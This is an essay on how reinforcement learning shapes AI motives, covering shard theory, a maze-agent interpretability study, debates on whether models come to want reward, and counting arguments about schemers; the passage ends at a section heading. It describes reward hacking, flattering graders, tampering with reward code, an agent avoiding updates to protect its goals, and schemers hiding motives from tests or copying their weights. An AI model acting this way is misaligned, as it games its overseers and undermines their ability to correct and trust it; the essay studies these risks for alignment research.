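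Suppose training rewards R across an enormous range of environments, including some entirely new to the agent. A collection of habits adds up to some proxy for R, and in at least one environment, following the proxy will fail to achieve R, so training will correct the agent. Only an agent aimed at R itself would avoid correction everywhere. Some environments also offer so few resources that the agent must devote all of them to R. Any other want lowers its score there, and training removes that want in proportion to how much it distracts the agent.

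Ruthenis accepts much of the opposing view. He agrees that habits are faster than planning and often work just as well, that shards seem to be a real stage in an agent's development, and that a real training run may stop partway through that development, as he thinks happened with humans. He also clarified that by R he meant the natural goal behind a set of rewards, such as winning a race, not the reward signal.

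The weak point is the inference that an agent pursues R if it needs no correction. For a policy with two actions, the REINFORCE update, α·p(1 − p), is zero both when the agent always takes the rewarded action and when it never does. A critic in the discussion below the essay pointed out that an agent also receives no corrections if it stops exploring or breaks out of training. An agent with a different goal might also perform well in order to avoid correction, a possibility discussed in the debate over schemers.

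In one of the critic's examples, a boat in the racing game CoastRunners happens to circle in a lagoon, scores points for it, and learns to circle more. It then hardly ever reaches the finish line, so training has little chance to reinforce finishing. In another, MuZero has already been trained to play chess well, and someone then rewards it only for sending its king out unprotected towards the enemy pawns. Because it has learned to keep its king safe, it never makes the move that would earn the reward.

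Ruthenis granted that he sometimes forgot to account for exploration, but replied that the chess program in this example receives no reinforcement at all, so it doesn't get better at anything. An agent that becomes generally capable must have earned reinforcement in many unfamiliar situations, and he argued that this would train its problem-solving machinery to serve R. The critic answered that such machinery is useful for whatever the agent wants. Human planning evolved under selection for fitness, yet people can use it to pursue almost any goal.

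The argument also risks being circular, as the critic pointed out early on. If every agent with stray goals can be explained by training that wasn't varied enough, no result could count against the argument. To make a prediction, Ruthenis must claim that stray goals disappear within the amount of variety and training that developers actually use.

One commenter on Turner's original question doubted that they would, because established habits might resist replacement. A new habit that worked ten times as well would win, but one that worked 1.1 times as well might not. The simplest policy gradient gives a milder result. If the agent uses the new habit with probability q, and the new and old habits earn r′ and r, the average step towards the new one is

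αq(1 − q)(r′ − r)

Training shifts the agent toward a new habit whenever that habit earns more than the old one, but the shift can be slow. If the old habit earns a reward of 1, a new habit that earns 10 initially takes over 90 times as fast as one that earns 1.1. Training could easily end before the smaller improvement has had much effect, which would leave the agent with an old proxy that was nearly good enough.

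A single objective is therefore most plausible when training is long and varied, exploration keeps uncovering cases where habits fail, and planning takes little enough compute to be practical. Either narrow training or habits that already earn nearly all the reward would be enough to produce many drives instead.

### The 2023 study of a maze-solving network

Both sides used the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese as a test case. Ruthenis predicted that under ideal training such agents would converge on seeking cheese rather than things correlated with it. Turner supervised a project that examined the internals of one of the networks. The project's members each recorded predictions before they saw the results so that hindsight would not mislead them, as Turner explains in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*.

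*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of 3.5 million weights that takes an image of the maze as input. During training, the cheese lay at random within the 5×5 block of squares in the top-right corner, and the agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching it. Training used 100,000 different mazes and 200 million time steps. The team then sampled 10,000 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the corner block and the agent had to choose at some fork between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner.

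The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others it headed for the corner instead. A statistical model using only three distances predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy on held-out mazes. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even when the team controlled for the number of steps along the path. An agent that was only planning the shortest route would not use the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it.

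They also looked for the part of the network responsible. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers, and in 11 of them the high values marked the position of the cheese. The team replaced the contents of these channels with values from other mazes. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but only 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent past the real cheese to a spot the team chose. Moving the cheese itself was more effective, so other parts of the network must have tracked it too.

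The team could also adjust the two pulls separately. Subtracting the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to go there, and making both changes at once produced both effects. Mini and colleagues interpret the agent as having several goals that depend on context, much as shard theory predicts.

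These results could also come from an agent with a single objective. One reader suggested that the channels might hold the network's belief about where the cheese is. An agent with a single fixed goal would also go to the wrong place if someone altered that belief, just as a driver with the wrong address would. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which fits this reading. Switching between targets doesn't rule out a single objective either. An agent could maximise one sum in which the value of the cheese fades with distance and the value of the corner doesn't, and it would go to whichever was worth more from where it stood. (Later work on maze agents measured how coherent such preferences are.) The study does rule out the simplest single objectives, in which the agent always wants the cheese or always wants the corner.

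Vendrov had suggested that search might be worthwhile in randomised mazes because they offer few shortcuts, but in this experiment going to the corner was a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks, with cheese placed in regions ranging from a single square to 15×15, and the behavioural findings were mostly consistent across them. Even the agent trained on the largest region sometimes went to the corner, although that region covered every square in many of the mazes. The extra variety in cheese placement did not produce an agent that sought only cheese, but Ruthenis's argument concerns training far more varied than one game with one kind of reward.

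Another reader thought a stronger learner would behave differently and offered an even bet that DreamerV3, an algorithm that also learns a model of its environment, would find the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that. He didn't think the original network was too weak, since a version with a quarter as many channels per layer had also learned to reach the cheese every time in training. But a network can master the training mazes and still pursue the wrong goal in new ones. If DreamerV3 won the bet after training on the same mazes and rewards, a forecaster would need to know the learning algorithm as well as the reinforcement schedule.

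## Whether gradient descent can reach an agent that wants reward

An agent that wanted reward for its own sake would have a reason to do well at any task, so reward-seeking is a natural forecast for a system trained on many kinds of problem. Alex Turner argued against this forecast in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He reasoned that training strengthens what an agent already does, so an agent that never thinks about reward may never come to want it. Paul Christiano replied that local search is a much weaker obstacle than Turner suggested.

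### What reward does to an agent

Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one, whether or not it explicitly represents reward.

Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. As in shard theory, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If none of those thoughts concerned reward, the update doesn't directly strengthen a wish for reward. In a similar example, a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, and the robot later works out what the button does. Its past updates strengthened decisions about trash. If the robot pressed the button itself, that would only train it to press the button more, and Turner sees no reason why it would want that.

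An early agent might think "putting the trash away will lead to reward" and have that thought reinforced. Turner answers that a robot in a blue room might equally think that putting the trash away will lead to a blue wall. The comparison is imperfect, because the wall stays blue whatever the robot does, while expected reward differs between actions and so can help the robot choose.

He also rejects the inference that because training selects for reward, it produces agents that want reward. If an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching reward, the goal and red things. He expects the agent to come to want one of the things correlated with reward before it wants reward itself. A capable agent would then avoid pressing the reward button to protect the motive it already had.

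Turner allowed that reward might become a secondary motive. He also thought that a broad mix of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, because those thoughts apply to tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets. In later notes on the essay, he limited its scope to policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and withdrew the claim that reward always reinforces the computations that preceded it.

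In the formula for the joke-telling robot, a feature's weight grows whenever the feature is present, even if the weight started at zero and the feature had no influence on the joke. An agent can therefore start to act on "this will earn reward" without having used that feature to make decisions before, as long as its network already represents it.

### Christiano's reply

In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to favour reward-seeking over time. If one model has a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect training to find it, even though some obstacle could prevent this.

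He added that Turner's scepticism would rule out too much. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, seems to use the meanings of words as well as statistics about which words occur together, and that would be hard to explain if training could never introduce a new kind of thought.

Turner replied that predicting text is an easier case because every example supplies the correct next word, whereas reinforcement learning only scores what the agent tried. He also argued that training an agent to turn right when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there, requires features that tell exits from walls. It doesn't require a feature for the place in memory where the computer stores the reward.

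This is a good answer when the maze alone determines the reward. Christiano's argument is stronger when the reward differs from the intended task, as it usually does. Suppose a grader misjudges one answer in a hundred, and on those answers a reward-seeker gets 1 while an agent trying to do the task gets 0. The reward-seeker's average advantage is only 0.01, but it arises in ordinary episodes, without any unusual action such as seizing the reward button.

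Lukas Finnveden made the same distinction in the discussion. He argued that Turner's story seems plausible if reward diverges from the task only when the AI seizes control of the reward. It is less plausible if human ratings always deviate slightly from the task, because the agent can then almost always gain by considering what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes replied that a small advantage in reward might not decide the outcome, since regularisation (a penalty on the weights, for example) could favour a motive that scores slightly worse.

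### The raspberry and the blueberry

Turner also argued that an agent might prevent its own training from changing what it wants. His example is an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry and faces a maze containing a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. The agent understands training well enough to predict that reaching the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries in future. Because it wants raspberries, it stays away. Training then has no blueberry episode to learn from, so the expected update towards blueberries is zero.

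Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward that would cause it. He argued that any sensible planning agent would take the blueberry, and he was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans using a learned model of its environment, would too.

The disagreement depends on how the agent scores its plans. EfficientZero's designers built it to prefer plans with more predicted reward, so Cannell is probably right about that algorithm. But an agent trained by policy gradient might learn to plan and to score its plans by how many raspberries they would produce. It could predict a reward of 100 without wanting it. Turner compares this to people who avoid a vice because they know that indulging once makes the next time more likely.

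However, policy gradient can also train an agent to track reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that many reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. For example, an agent might repeatedly choose between two levers, only one of which gives reward, and the rewarding lever changes from time to time. A network that receives no input can only learn to favour one lever, and it keeps pulling that lever after a change. A network that receives its recent rewards as input can learn to switch levers after several failures, and once trained, it can do this without further changes to its weights. REINFORCE can find this strategy because using past rewards to choose a lever increases later rewards.

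The lever-puller's behaviour follows reward, but that doesn't show whether the network would pass Turner's test. The network's whole task is to get reward, so pursuing reward and doing the task never require different actions.

### The size of the step

How well the raspberry agent can protect itself depends on how rarely it tries the blueberry. For a policy that picks the better of two actions with probability p = σ(θ), the average REINFORCE step on θ is, as before, α·p(1 − p)·Δ, where α is the learning rate and Δ is the difference in reward. At p = 0.5, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25. At p = 0.000001, it is about one millionth, or roughly 250,000 times smaller. For small p, the number of average steps needed to bring the better action up to 50% is roughly 1/(α·p·Δ). With a learning rate of 0.1, a fuller calculation gives:

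| Starting probability | Steps if the better action earns 1 more | Steps if it earns 0.01 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 130 | about 13,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1,100 | about 110,000 |
| 0.001 | about 10,000 | about 1 million |
| 0.000001 | about 10 million | about 1 billion |

These are averages, and a single run can look very different. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of trying an action in each episode has about a 90% chance of never trying it in 100,000 episodes. But if it does reach the blueberry once, basic REINFORCE raises θ by about 0.1 × 100 = 10, which raises its chance of going for the next blueberry from one in a million to about 2%. The raspberry agent would therefore have to avoid the blueberry almost without fail, unless the training method capped the size of each update, as many do.

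The same problem arises with more than two actions. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows that the expected update for a prompt is close to zero whenever the model's answers earn nearly the same reward, as they do when almost all of them fail or almost all succeed. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) applies a similar result to models that can succeed, make an error or give a fallback response for partial credit. A model that has learned to always fall back gets hardly any push towards success.

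With three options, the better one can even lose ground while it is still fairly common. Suppose response 1 earns 1 and has probability 0.1, response 2 earns 0.9 and has probability 0.2, and everything else earns nothing. The average reward is 0.28. Policy gradient pushes each response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average:

- response 1: 0.1 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.072
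- response 2: 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.28) = 0.124

Training reinforces the worse response more strongly because the model already gives it more often. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes an example in which the model starts out giving the second response twice as often as the best one. It proves that the probability of the best response falls to the order of e^(−1/(4√ε)) before the policy gets within ε of the best possible reward. For ε = 0.0001, that is about 10⁻¹¹. The probability eventually recovers if training follows the exact gradient, but a real run has to sample responses and would almost certainly never sample the best one again.

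This weakens Christiano's argument from lower loss. Reward-seeking could earn slightly more reward than a wish to do the task and still fall behind early in training because that wish was more common at the start.

### Which rare behaviours training can still reach

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues trained models to produce a film quotation to test how starting probability affects learning. When they rewarded only the complete quotation, a model that started with a probability of about 3.5% made no progress for 40 steps, then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. The models also differed in size, but one model that they trained to avoid the quotation then failed to relearn it. Rewards for partial matches, based on how many edits would turn the output into the target, could teach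 behaviour that a model initially had almost no chance of producing.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified language model in which only the final layer learns. If the model already gives the right answer with probability p, the number of graded attempts it needs grows roughly as 1/p. If it does no better than chance on an answer of N words, the number may grow exponentially with N. Grading each word as the model produces it removes this exponential growth.

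For example, a six-digit combination lock has a million possible codes, and someone who learns only whether the whole code is right may have to try nearly all of them. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, 60 tries are enough.

Limited exploration can keep training from reinforcing a motive whose only advantage comes from an action the agent almost never takes, such as altering the code that computes its reward. It is much less of an obstacle when the motive leads to common actions. For example, a coding model might think "the tests will accept this" and write an ordinary solution. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that thought is itself a sampled action, so training can make it more common.

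The effect can then spread to rare actions, making them more likely before the agent has ever tried them. Suppose the network has a weight on a feature that means "this is likely to score well", and this feature is 1 for pressing the reward button and 0 for the usual alternative. If ordinary tasks raise the weight by 5, the odds of pressing the button rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A one-in-a-million chance becomes about one in 7,000. Ordinary successes may also strengthen a concern for the task, so this example doesn't show that reward-seeking will win.

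### Stepping stones

Gradient descent takes small steps, so it may take a long time to learn a target even when the data contain everything the network needs. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) studies this problem in a setting where there are no actions to explore. A network receives d inputs and must learn a target that depends on only a few of them, without being told which.

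Let each input be +1 or −1 at random, and compare two targets:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

x₁x₂x₃

The longer target is easier to learn. A network that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 3 on it. Learning x₁ lowers the error to 2, adding x₁x₂ lowers it to 1, and adding the last term lowers it to 0. For the product alone, predicting 0 gives an error of 1, and predicting c·x₁ or c·x₁x₂ raises the error to 1 + c². Only a prediction that involves all three inputs can lower it.

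The leap measures this difficulty. List the target's terms in the order that introduces new variables most gradually. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any one term introduces:

Leap = min over orders π of max over i of |S_π(i) \ (S_π(1) ∪ … ∪ S_π(i−1))|

Here S_π(i) is the set of variables in the i-th term under order π, and the backslash removes variables that earlier terms contain. The longer target has leap 1, and the product alone has leap 3.

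For a target of leap L, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs about d^max(L−1, 1) steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, the longer target would take about 100 steps and the product about 10,000. A product of six variables would take about 10 billion steps. Adding the term x₁x₂x₃ to that product would reduce this to about 10,000, and adding a full staircase of terms would reduce it to about 100.

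Training can learn the isolated product because a network's random initial weights already combine the relevant inputs slightly. For a product of three out of d inputs, this gives a signal of order 1/d on the relevant inputs and 1/d² on the others, or roughly 0.01 and 0.0001 when d is 100. SGD has to build up this faint signal over many noisy steps.

Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs. The proof applies to a restricted class of targets and to networks trained one layer at a time, with limits on the size of the weights. In an experiment where both layers were trained in the ordinary way, the error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network found another group of variables.

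This qualifies the idea that a network with billions of weights can always escape a poor solution. A downhill direction may exist, but the slope can be so shallow that following it takes longer than any training run. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* extends the account of learning in stages to networks that use convolution and to those that use attention, as most language models do.

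*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies a smaller case, in which the target is the sum of two simple units that respond to different directions in the input. Training first finds the direction halfway between them (leap 1) and only later separates them (leap 2). By analogy, an agent might first learn what pleasing the grader and doing the task have in common, and distinguish the two much later, though nobody has shown that motives follow this pattern.

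### Short programs that training misses

The leap results are also evidence against using description length to predict what training will find. The target x₁x₂x₃ has a shorter description than the staircase that contains it, but it takes longer to learn.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) examines parity programs, a family of short programs that are hard for SGD to learn. A parity program checks whether the number of 1s among k chosen inputs is odd or even. With n inputs, there are N possible programs, one for each way to choose k of the n inputs. The paper proves that a version of SGD that changes one weight at a time and stores each example's gradient in b bits needs at least on the order of √N/2ᵇ fresh examples.

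Suppose the program uses 50 of 100 inputs. Specifying which ones takes about 96 bits, so the program is short. With 16-bit gradients, the bound is still about 5 billion examples, ignoring a constant factor. The bound shrinks quickly as precision rises, so it is weak for smaller parity problems.

Their experiments also support this. Transformers trained on parity, primality and similar tasks often fitted their training examples but failed on new ones. Singhal and colleagues then asked a pretrained language model to propose whole programs, ran each one, and kept the program with the fewest errors on held-out examples. This method often recovered the exact rule from 200 examples. On primality, the model first proposed rules about digits, then rules about remainders, and eventually a standard test for prime numbers.

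The successful method could jump between programs, whereas SGD had to improve a network through small changes. But gradient descent had also trained the language model that proposed the programs, and that training on text and code had given the model parts it could combine into a program. A search that cannot reach a solution from random weights may reach it easily from a pretrained model.

### From functions to motives

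Leap complexity is useful here mainly because it suggests asking whether each part of a motive increases reward before the rest is in place. It doesn't give a number for how hard it is to learn to want reward, because the theory assumes a fixed target and independent random inputs, whereas a motive is a way of choosing actions, and the features of real tasks are correlated.

Gradient descent might not turn Turner's trash robot into an agent that wants reward. The robot would need a concept of reward, some knowledge of what produces it, and a tendency to act on that knowledge. If none of these increased reward without the others, learning them would resemble learning x₁x₂x₃ alone. A language model starts with the concept. It also scores higher when it guesses what a grader means by an unclear instruction, or checks which cases the tests cover. Both habits could be steps towards caring about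 the grader's verdict for its own sake.

Turner accepted much of this in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He withdrew his argument that a system would have to start wanting reward before it knew what reward was, because language models already know the concept when reinforcement learning begins. He considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

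As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step into changing its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that training had not made tampering common. It is weaker evidence about whether the model wanted a high score, because a model with that motive might seldom think of changing the code. OpenAI has since tried to measure a preference for the grader more directly, including in its o3 model.

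Some readers of Turner's reassessment doubted that his strict definition matters in practice, because a model that games its tests can cause much the same trouble whether or not it would overwrite its recorded reward. Another reader replied that developers who expected a true reward optimiser would work harder to protect the reward function. For a language model that already understands grading, how strongly training favours either motive depends largely on how often the grader rewards something other than the intended task.

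## A coding agent whose reward several motives would earn equally

Suppose developers train a coding agent by reinforcement learning. The agent's reward for each task is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like the answer. A few of the tests are wrong, and the reward model gives extra points for flattery.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen uses a causal graph drawn by Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, to examine which motives this kind of training would select. In the graph, several very different motives earn the highest possible reward, so reward alone doesn't determine which of them the agent will have.

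### Following a motive through the graph

Mallen treats an agent's decisions as the combined work of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the agent that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is how much the agent's actions depend on it. One way to measure this would be to disable the pattern and calculate how far the action probabilities move, using KL divergence. (Mallen offers this only as an illustration, since it isn't clear that deleting part of a network removes anything as meaningful as a motive.)

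In simplified form, the graph shows what a pattern's actions can cause:

actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term outcomes

Reward in training leads to influence in deployment, when people use the trained system, because policy gradient strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions. To assess a motive, a forecaster works out what a competent agent with that motive would do in training, then traces how much those actions would increase the motive's influence in deployment.

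Whether two motives earn equal reward can depend on what the agent is able to do. An agent might want a high number in the log file where developers record its rewards. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, it earns as much as an agent that wants reward itself. If it can edit the file, it will, but the edit doesn't increase the reward used in training.

Some invented figures show how the motives compare. Suppose each task has ten tests, and the reward model gives 5 points for an honest summary of the work and 6 for a flattering one. On one task in 20, one of the tests is wrong, so correct code passes only nine. A skilled agent would then earn:

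| What the agent wants | What it does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code, honestly described | Fails the wrong tests, writes honest summaries | 14.95 |
| Passed tests | Satisfies the wrong tests too, writes honest summaries | 15 |
| Passed tests and pleased reviewers | Satisfies the wrong tests, flatters | 16 |
| Reward | Satisfies the wrong tests, flatters | 16 |
| Power later, for a goal of its own | Satisfies the wrong tests, flatters | 16 |

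An agent that wants reward gets the highest possible score because reward is the only thing in the graph that leads to influence. Mallen counts reward-seekers as a kind of fitness-seeker, an agent that wants influence in deployment or a close cause of it.

An agent that wants power later is a schemer. For example, it might want to make as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and do well in training to keep the influence that would let it make more. Its goal is at the far end of the graph, but it reaches that goal by getting reward. Mallen notes that real schemers could score lower, because they might hold back on safety research, try to copy their weights to another computer, or mistake a trap for a real chance to seize power.

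The agent that wants both to pass tests and to please reviewers has what Mallen calls a kludge, a collection of narrower motives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Some of these motives may be active only in certain contexts. Mallen cites a model trained by Anthropic researchers that cared about cheating on tests when it was coding but behaved well in chat. A kludge can also include fixed habits that have no aim, so shard theory's contextual drives fit this category.

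If an agent with a patchwork of motives has no habit suited to a new training environment but knows what would score well there, training strengthens whatever makes it act on that knowledge. This favours a general motive over the patchwork. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case a patchwork with one motive for each could earn the full reward.

### Why the intended motive scores less

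In the example, an agent that wants correct code and describes it honestly loses 1.05 points per task. One remedy is to fix the tests and the reward model. Another, called inoculation prompting, is to instruct the agent during training to do what the grader rewards. An agent that wants to follow instructions no longer loses points for doing so if it is told to make every test pass, even a wrong one.

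Training might also change what a well-meaning agent believes rather than what it wants. After losing points on incorrect tests, it might conclude that the developers want it to hard-code the expected answers. Mallen points out that this agent, unlike one that had come to want to pass tests, would stop if the developers convinced it that they didn't want hard-coded answers.

A lower score doesn't eliminate the intended motive. It could still control most of the agent's behaviour while a few less influential habits, such as flattery, pick up the remaining points. Mallen also expects training to stop well short of the best possible score. He therefore compares his method to Bayesian inference, in which selection updates a prior:

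odds after training ≈ odds before selection × relative success in training

As in CoinRun, motives that earn equal reward keep their initial odds. (The comparison is loose, because strong selection can eventually erase some initial biases, such as habits from pretraining, but not others.)

### What the graph leaves out

The graph describes a single episode and treats every episode alike. Modeling strong path dependence, which Mallen considers somewhat plausible, would require a long chain of graphs, one for each stage of training.

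Besides running the training algorithm, developers test the agent, reject versions they dislike and train again. This works against a simple reward-seeker, which would reveal its motive if developers openly offered it reward for unwanted behaviour. It works less well against a schemer, which aims to be in use later and so has a reason to pass the tests. Repeated testing could therefore select for the intended motive or for a schemer that is good at hiding its motive.

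Events after training may also shape an agent's motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* compares this to human culture, which accounts for many motives that ancestral selection doesn't explain. AI agents that share memories and learn from each other could develop new motives in a similar way. An agent that keeps learning in deployment also has no fixed point at which its influence is final. In the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen suggests choosing a time t and asking which motives will have influence then. He also thinks that if AI systems take over most of the work of building AI, their methods may differ so much from today's that the behavioral selection model no longer helps.

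### Counting goals

Carlsmith examines several reasons training might favor one motive over others that earn the same reward. He assumes that training has produced an agent that has goals and situational awareness, meaning it understands how developers are training it. In 2023 he estimated about a 25% chance that such an agent would be a schemer if developers trained it with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

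His counting argument starts from the range of goals that would earn full reward. An agent that isn't scheming needs a goal closely tied to what training rewards, such as passed tests or reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness. Any of these could give it a reason to score well now and gain power later, if it cares about the distant future and playing along in training is a good way to get power. So there are many more kinds of schemer than of non-schemer. In the strict version, training is equally likely to produce each model that earns full reward, so it probably produces a schemer.

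Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict version. He notes that hardly any arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet factories build cars. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer. If each step of gradient descent could halve the range of remaining goals, 100 steps in the right direction would cancel that advantage, and training a very large model may take over a million steps. But in the coding example, the schemer and the reward-seeker earn the same reward, so the steps would favour the reward-seeker only if something other than reward pushed them that way.

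He is moved by the version he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so without a good reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Chinese food is a reasonable guess, but Bob may prefer Mexican. Similarly, SGD's inductive bias may favor some goals over others, and we can't learn which by counting them.

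### The overfitting objection

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that the same reasoning wrongly implies that neural networks will almost always overfit, meaning that they will get their training examples right but fail on new ones. Far more functions overfit than generalise, because an overfitting function can do anything on new examples.

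Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from questions to answers. The training set fixes only 992 of the answers, which leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions that fit it perfectly. A function drawn at random from these would get about one new question in 20,000 right, yet networks trained on this problem generalise.

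Networks generalize even though they are able to overfit. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. The resulting networks got nearly all their training examples right but did about as well as chance on new ones. In one experiment, bad solutions like these scored below 53% on new examples, where chance was 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5%, even though the bad solutions were close by in weight space.

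Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The trouble is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then draw a random line across the circle from edge to edge. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is:

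- 1/3, if one picks the line's two endpoints at random on the circle
- 1/2, if one picks a random radius and a random point on it, then draws the line through that point at right angles to the radius
- 1/4, if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle

The answer to the question depends on how you draw the line. Similarly, a count of goals is informative only to the extent that training picks goals in a way that resembles how you count them.

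Belrose and Pope also doubt that an agent has a separate goal for training to pick. They regard goals as descriptions of behaviour, so an agent learns habits first and an observer may later find a goal that summarises them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how evolution could make a frog aim at flies instead of small black dots, when both aims would feed it equally well. Belrose and Pope answer that evolution only has to make the frog behave well in the situations it is likely to meet. This is a fair answer while those situations stay the same, but the two descriptions predict different behaviour when the frog sees a black pellet. An agent that reasons explicitly about its goals is also harder to describe as a bundle of habits. If someone books a flight because they want to visit New York, the goal helped to cause the booking.

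Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection defeats the strict counting argument, but it gives weaker support for an estimate that low. An overfitting network fails on new problems of the same kind as those in training, whereas a schemer would do as well on new coding tasks as an honest agent. SGD avoids overfitting, which shows that it favours some property of functions that generalise, but not whether honest agents have more of that property than schemers.

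### Counting weights instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had also used counting arguments, replied that such arguments should count algorithms, or the weight settings that implement them, rather than functions. A simple function has many more such settings than a complicated one, so this count predicts that networks will generalise.

As Wentworth argued for compact mechanisms, a short rule leaves more of the weights free to take any value. An arbitrary table of answers to all the four-digit addition questions would take up about 179 megabytes, while the rule for addition fits in a few lines of code. Far more settings of the weights therefore implement addition than implement such a table.

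Steve Byrnes applied the same idea to motives in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He noted that the phrase "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". A program can likewise be shorter if it specifies only that there is a goal and lets the random digits that follow determine it, but that goal is almost certainly not helpfulness. He added that a capable schemer can give the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so training doesn't rule out random goals. His argument assumes that the agent can already plan and deceive.

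Belrose answered that neural networks aren't strings of digits, and that nobody had shown that more weight settings produce schemers than honest agents. She suggested making the argument with existing mathematical theories of how very wide networks learn. Hubinger liked the idea but said it is hard to connect the low-level properties in those theories to something like deception. The replies therefore show that a counting argument need not predict overfitting, but they don't settle whether more weight settings produce schemers or honest agents. Mallen knew of hardly any more recent work on such biases when asked in the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*.

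### Does SGD sample by volume?

A count of weight settings is useful only if SGD is more likely to find solutions that have more of them. This would follow from the hypothesis of Chris Mingard and colleagues, which Carlsmith discusses, that SGD resembles repeated random draws from the distribution of initial weights. If P(f) is the share of random networks that compute the function f, then for any f that fits the data,

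P(f | data) = P(f) / Σ P(g)

where the sum runs over every function g that fits. P(f) is the function's volume in the space of weights.

The volume each goal fills can matter more than the number of goals. Suppose (again with invented figures) that networks with an honest motive fill 10⁻²⁰ of the space, and that a million schemer goals fill 10⁻³⁰ each. Together the schemers fill 10⁻²⁴, so the honest motive is 10,000 times as likely as scheming. If each of the million schemer goals filled 10⁻²⁴ instead, scheming would be 100 times as likely as the honest motive.

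In 2020 Mingard and colleagues reported that random sampling was a decent approximation to SGD in at least some settings. A 2021 article by Mingard discusses evidence that simple functions take up larger volumes of parameter space. In one experiment with networks that turn a row of binary inputs into a single binary output, the functions that random networks computed most often had low LZ complexity, a measure of how well a string compresses. Mingard connects this to a theoretical bound, P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c), in which P(f) is the probability that a random network computes f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and c doesn't depend on f. Carlsmith suspects that the bound is close to trivial, because one can always design a code that gives short descriptions to whatever is already likely, and he thinks the experiments are more informative.

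Copies of BERT, an early language model, sometimes generalise very differently after training on the same data. This doesn't by itself show path dependence, because repeated random draws would also differ. Carlsmith gives more weight to cases where the order of training tasks changes final performance. The stepping-stone results of Abbe and colleagues are also evidence against random sampling, at least in the problems they studied, because random draws should presumably find the shorter target first.

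The coding agent starts reinforcement learning with weights from pretraining, which has already taught it to write code and imitate people. The volume that a motive fills among random networks may therefore be a poor predictor of how easily further training can reach that motive from the pretrained weights.

### Simplicity and speed

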